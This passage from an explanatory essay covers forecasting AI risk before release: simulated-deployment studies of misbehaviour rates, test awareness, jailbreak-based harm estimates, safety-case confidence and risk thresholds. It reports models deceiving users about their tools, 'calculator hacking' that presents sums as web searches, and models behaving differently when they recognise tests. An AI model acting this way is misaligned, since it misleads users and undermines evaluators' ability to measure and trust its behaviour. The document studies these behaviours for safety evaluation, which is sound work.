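A developer can test such estimates by making them before release and comparing them with what happens afterwards. OpenAI has done this for ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had new models rewrite the last answer in real conversations with earlier models, as in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6. An automated grader then measured how often the new answers showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. After release, the same grader measured the real rates.

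The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The team fixed its predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but made those for the earlier models in retrospect.

Adversarial tests built from prompts that broke an old model seem to be poor predictors of how often ordinary users will have trouble with a new one. OpenAI's usual safety test consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by at least half, that test correctly predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, little better than chance. The simulation was right 92% of the time on the same categories.

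OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation's predicted rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a high correlation is easier to get when some behaviours are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change since the previous model. It did better mainly in categories where rates changed, and was more accurate than that assumption in eight of those 11.

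The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software rather than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold without those differences.

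Rates of misbehaviour also varied while a single model was in use, often by more than they differed between successive models. Updates to the model's instructions may explain part of this. An estimate that was right on release day can therefore be out of date a few weeks later.

Simulated conversations have another advantage over ordinary tests, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled nearly all the ordinary tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

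Outsiders can try a version of the method with public data. Williams and colleagues used 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, and their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent private data.

These forecasts cover what ordinary users will encounter, which is their main limitation for red-teaming. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million conversations. The comparison also used the same grader before and after release, so both figures omit anything the grader misses.

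No developer appears to have published an estimate of harm from deliberate misuse before a release and then compared it with incidents. For the worst harms, the comparison would take a very long time to be informative. Suppose one forecast puts the rate of catastrophes at 0.1 a year and another at one a year. A year without a catastrophe has a 90% chance under the first forecast and a 37% chance under the second, so one such year is only weak evidence for the lower forecast. Developers could learn faster by forecasting more frequent events, such as how many jailbreaks are confirmed each month or how long it takes someone to publish a universal one.

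### Whether a single number is worth having

Attempts to produce a single figure provide the strongest evidence against relying on one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, it estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage, with and without AI. The AI systems of the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine.

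For one of the models, nine security experts made estimates, discussed their disagreements and estimated again. They differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. Clymer and colleagues' calculation needs the same uncertain quantities.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly doubts add up in a fragment of a safety case with seven independent parts, all of which had to be true. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer would need to be 99.3% confident in each part, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. With 90% confidence in each part, confidence in the conclusion would be only 48%. It could be higher if the case had several separate arguments for the same claim.

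The remaining-risk formula has the same weakness. If d is between 0.6 and 0.9, f between 0.5 and 0.9, g between 0.7 and 0.95, and s between 0.2 and 0.8, the remaining share could be anywhere from 38% to 96%. A developer who reported only a figure from the middle would hide that uncertainty.

Expected harm can also hide how bad the worst case is. A 1% chance of $1 billion in damage has the same expected value as a certain loss of $10 million, but few people would treat them alike. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that regulators in other industries, at least for deaths, more often set limits for several levels of severity than for a single expected value.

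A developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and a decision without numbers contains a hidden judgement about risk. Other industries set numerical limits. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that fixing limits in advance makes it harder for a company to convince itself to accept whatever risk it finds. Crossing a limit could trigger further tests or a report to the company's board, rather than automatically deciding whether to release the model.

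Murray and colleagues also argue for publishing uncertain numbers, because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. Barrett and colleagues found numerical confidence hard to justify, but thought that estimating it improves the safety case.

A rough estimate can be enough if every value in its range leads to the same decision. Suppose the developer in the worked example will accept up to $20 million of added harm a year. The estimate is $3.5 million if attackers have to work for every answer and $13.5 million if each attacker can find a universal jailbreak in eight weeks, so the developer can release the model without knowing which is right. A published jailbreak that kept working would raise the estimate to $36.5 million, above the limit. The decision depends less on the red team's exact hours than on how quickly the developer would notice and block a published jailbreak.
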